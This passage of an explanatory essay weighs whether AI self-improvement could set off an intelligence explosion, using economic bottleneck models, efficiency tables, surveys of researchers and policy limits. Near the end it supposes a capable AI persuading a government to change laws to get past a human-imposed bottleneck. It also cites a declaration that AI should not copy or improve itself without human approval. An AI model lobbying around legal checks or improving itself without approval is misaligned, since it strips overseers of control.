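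The calculation is too pessimistic in one respect. It keeps the output of every other task fixed, so the people whose work AI takes over produce nothing. If they all moved into the remaining jobs and were as productive as the people already there, the gain at 0.3 would still be only about 48%.

### Why a growth spurt fades

The same thing can happen inside a single AI system, as in the example by Cunningham and colleagues of a system with two necessary processes, of which AI is good at improving only one. Because the computing costs of the two processes add up, overall efficiency A is given by

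1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

where A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two processes. The table starts with each process using 50 units of computation and improves only the second.

| Efficiency of the second process | Total computation | Overall efficiency | Overall gain if the second process improves by another 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 times | 100 | 1 | 0.5% |
| 2 times | 75 | 1.33 | 0.33% |
| 4 times | 62.5 | 1.6 | 0.2% |
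| 10 times | 55 | 1.82 | 0.09% |
| 1,000 times | 50.05 | 2 | 0.001% |

Even a perfect second process would only double overall efficiency. The feedback loop dies out because AI improves only if overall efficiency rises, and each further improvement to the second process raises it by less, as the last column shows.

Progress can still be very fast at first. Suppose both processes used to double in efficiency every year, so overall efficiency grew by about 6% a month. AI then starts doubling the efficiency of the second process every month. If we ignore the slow improvement of the first, overall efficiency grows by 33% in the first month, 20% in the second, 11% in the third, 6% in the fourth and 3% in the fifth. By the fourth month, growth is back to its old rate, although AI is still improving its half just as fast. The near-doubling of pace that METR found at Anthropic could be the early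 part of such a temporary speedup.

A spurt can also end because an algorithm is close to its limit. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, it can run at most twice as fast on that chip. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as in running a finished model more efficiently, and least in designing new architectures.

But a spurt also changes which process is most worth improving. Once the first process uses nearly all the computation, a 1% improvement in it raises overall efficiency by almost 1%, so a company would assign its AI agents to improve it. Progress stalls only if the agents remain bad at that work.

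### The race between automation and bottlenecks

A weak link limits growth only until AI learns to do the task, so the speed of automation matters as much as the weak links. In one of two simulations by Jones and Tonetti, machines improve as they have in American business since 1950, about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at the same tasks. Growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than on the old trend. Balsinde (2026), in *Past Automation and Future AI*, a summary of a talk by the two economists, reports that even with full automation, incomes reach infinity only after about two centuries.

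In the other simulation, machines everywhere improve as fast as in the computer industry, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth approaches 10% a year by 2040, and incomes become infinite shortly before 2060 unless people must always do some essential tasks. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) gives the simulation's 2040 growth rate as 13%, but predicts at least 30% because it expects automation to come earlier.

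What each side must believe about automation can be read off the model. When machines' share of income is steady, and leaving out a small drag that Jones and Tonetti expect to fade, growth in income per person is roughly

0.5% + 1.43 × x

where x is the percentage of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. Since 1950 x has averaged about 1.7%, which means the tasks left to people halve every 40 years. For growth of 30%, x would have to be about 21%, so the remaining tasks would halve roughly every three years. That seems possible for office work, but much harder to believe for plumbing and nursing, given the state of robots in late 2026.

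The historical figure is weak because Jones and Tonetti obtained it by asking ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far each had been automated in a given year. They call this a "heroic measurement". If the true rate of automation was half their estimate, the lower bound on machines' advantage over people in American business falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

According to Chan and colleagues, Davidson and colleagues added bottlenecks to their model and found that an intelligence explosion is still possible in principle if AI automates both software and hardware research fast enough.

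The simplest case in Jones and Tonetti's appendix, in which all tasks are alike, gives an idea of how fast that is. Suppose AI can do unlimited amounts of every research task it has mastered, and a fixed number of human researchers divide the rest among themselves. If f is the share of tasks that AI does, total research effort is proportional to

(1 / (1 − f))^(1/(1−σ))

Effort rises with f because people can concentrate on fewer tasks.

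| σ | Research effort if AI does 90% of tasks | Research effort if AI does 99% | Share of remaining human tasks AI must take over each year for effort to triple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 times | 100 times | 67% |
| 0.3 | 27 times | 720 times | 54% |
| 0.5 | 100 times | 10,000 times | 42% |

(With σ at 0, this is Amdahl's law.)

Research inputs have recently grown about threefold a year, so the last column shows what it would take to maintain that pace without hiring anyone. For research effort to keep accelerating, AI would have to take over a rising percentage of the remaining tasks each year, or reach full automation by a definite date. If automation stopped at 90%, it would produce a large one-time gain but no further acceleration from this source.

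Anthropic's figures come close to the required speed. Between March and August 2026, the share of research and development that AI did not do on its own fell from 99% to 74%. At that rate, it would halve in a year. But AI presumably took over the easiest work first, people still broadly supervised it, and five months is a short time. Any estimate of σ for AI research is mostly a guess for now because, according to Chan and colleagues, nobody has data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much they would slow research.

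### Ways around a bottleneck

AI doesn't have to do a slow task the way people do it. Jones and Tonetti give the example of tilling soil. Farmers first did it by hand, then with an ox and a plough, and now do it with a tractor steered by satellite. Each new method made the task less of a weak link.

The five dimensions offer several such detours. Better algorithms can substitute for chips. A shortage of robots would hold back new fabs but would hardly slow research that runs on existing chips. One slow dimension therefore does not necessarily hold back all the others. Even if chip production stopped growing, the software loop could continue for as long as its own returns allowed, though some new algorithms might work well only with more computation.

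Simulation can replace physical trials, but only up to a point. Take a hypothetical 24-month project to improve a chip manufacturing process, in which engineers spend 4 months on design and analysis and 20 on making and measuring wafers. If AI did the design and analysis instantly, the project would still take 20 months. If simulation also replaced half of the wafer trials, it would take 10 months, and if it replaced 90% of them, it would take two, a twelvefold speed-up. To double the speed again, simulation would have to replace half of the remaining trials, and these would probably be the ones where engineers understood the physics least. Engineers also need measurements to check whether a simulation is right. So for progress to keep accelerating, AI would have to keep finding new ways to avoid physical trials.

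Data is a good test case because developers have already found a workaround in some fields. According to Chan and colleagues, the supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support even the current pace of AI progress after 2028. In mathematics and programming, developers have got around this limit with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. In biology, checking an answer may require an experiment, which takes time and may be expensive and give an unclear result. This workaround is therefore much more useful for some abilities than for others.

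### What if AI accelerates only in narrow abilities?

The software loop requires an AI that is good at finding better algorithms, but that AI doesn't have to be able to run a hospital, repair a lithography machine or judge a business plan. Cunningham and colleagues therefore separate the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that raise economic output. They think a near-term acceleration is more likely in the narrow abilities alone than in all abilities.

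AI might then solve long-standing problems in mathematics and find new materials by calculation, while progress in messier fields stayed slow. So far, 2026 has looked a little like this. AI agents solved a famous problem about fluid flow, while most executives surveyed had seen no effect of AI on their firms. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that even fully automated AI research would not be enough for superintelligence in every domain.

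A narrow acceleration would cut several of the links between the five dimensions. AI would improve algorithms and circuit blocks, because a computer can score both, but it would help much less with manufacturing processes and robots. Without broadly useful products, it would also bring in less revenue to pay for chips.

One reply is that narrow progress could spill over. For example, an AI that was only trying to raise its benchmark scores might discover a way for models to learn a new job from very few examples, which would help with almost everything. Another is that the available data show no sign of a weakening link between computation and general capability, since scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen steadily as training computation has grown. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because benchmarks favour questions with answers that someone can check.

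### Researchers who doubt an explosion

The best-known case for gradual change is "AI as Normal Technology", an essay that the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published in April 2025. Thompson (2026) explains in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* that they see AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity, the car or the internet. On a website also called *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) describe what they call speed limits between a new capability and its economic effects. Companies have to turn the capability into products, change how their employees work and comply with regulations.

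Narayanan doesn't expect recursive self-improvement to be an exception. In an article published by O'Reilly, he illustrates how slow adoption is with figures from OpenAI's chief executive, who said that fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's free users and fewer than 7% of its paying users had been using its reasoning models on a given day.

This argument is strong for the economy but weak for the software loop, because an AI company can use a new model for its own research without waiting for customers to change their habits. Slow adoption does weaken the loops that run through revenue and robots, which depend on the rest of the world.

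Thompson accepts the economic half of the argument, since growth has been average, American unemployment is below 5%, and employment has risen even in some jobs that seemed easy to automate. But he thinks AI's dangers are abnormal. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves note that an attacker can do harm without waiting for any organisation to adopt AI. Jones similarly argues that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may make the risks arrive sooner, because damaging a single link can be enough to break the chain.

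AI researchers are divided too. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, and 20 called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. But 16 raised technical doubts about explosive growth. Eleven mentioned computing power as a possible limit and five mentioned data.

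Participants at universities were more sceptical than those at the leading AI companies. Several expected AI to be able to run experiments long before it had good ideas for them. A doctoral student argued that most research ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable, and that models tend to learn what is typical. Even experts with decades of experience struggle to recognise the valuable ideas in advance. Two participants thought that AI could easily produce ideas and that the hard part was telling good ones from bad. In Anthropic's later tests, Claude rarely improved on a researcher's strong decisions, which is consistent with this concern.

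Researchers at the companies replied mainly from experience. One said colleagues remembered that the objections raised two and four years earlier had all turned out to be false. That is a fair reason to distrust confident claims about what AI can't do, but it is weak evidence about diminishing returns or how long it takes to make a wafer. Each side also has a motive for its view. Academics told Field and colleagues that talk of an intelligence explosion can damage a reputation at a university, while sceptics noted that companies have investors to impress.

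The study can't show how common either view is. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, chosen partly through personal contacts, and interviewed nine academics and seven people then working at leading AI companies. The interviews also took place before most of the acceleration at Anthropic, as did a METR forecasting study from August 2025, cited by Cunningham and colleagues. In that study, experts gave a median chance of 20%, and experienced forecasters 8%, that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029.

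Some sceptics accept that AI is already improving itself. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* describes coding assistants that make hard technical problems approachable, but still predicts no fast takeoff. This position is close to the weak form of the claim.

### Limits that people choose

People create some bottlenecks deliberately. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in *The Economist* that local opposition stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and that developers had cancelled projects worth $85 billion over three years. That is about $28 billion a year, while AI capital spending was approaching $1 trillion in 2026. Opposition has therefore had little effect on total spending so far, but it could matter much more if it spread to the few places with enough electricity.

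Technologik's *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that many obstacles to using AI in the wider world are harder to overcome with better capabilities than people assume. This seems right for rules that require a person to decide. A more capable AI could fill in a permit application in seconds, but it could not shorten a legally fixed period for public objections. It might persuade a government to change the law, but that would be a more worrying way around the bottleneck.

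Governments could also restrict the software loop directly. AI scientists at an international meeting in Beijing declared that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. Such a rule would deliberately keep people as a weak link. Researchers interviewed by Field and colleagues disagreed about whether such limits would work. One objected that the more precisely a rule defines forbidden self-improvement, the less it has to do with the danger it is meant to prevent. Another thought compliance would be extremely hard to verify, and several preferred requiring companies to report how much of their research AI does.
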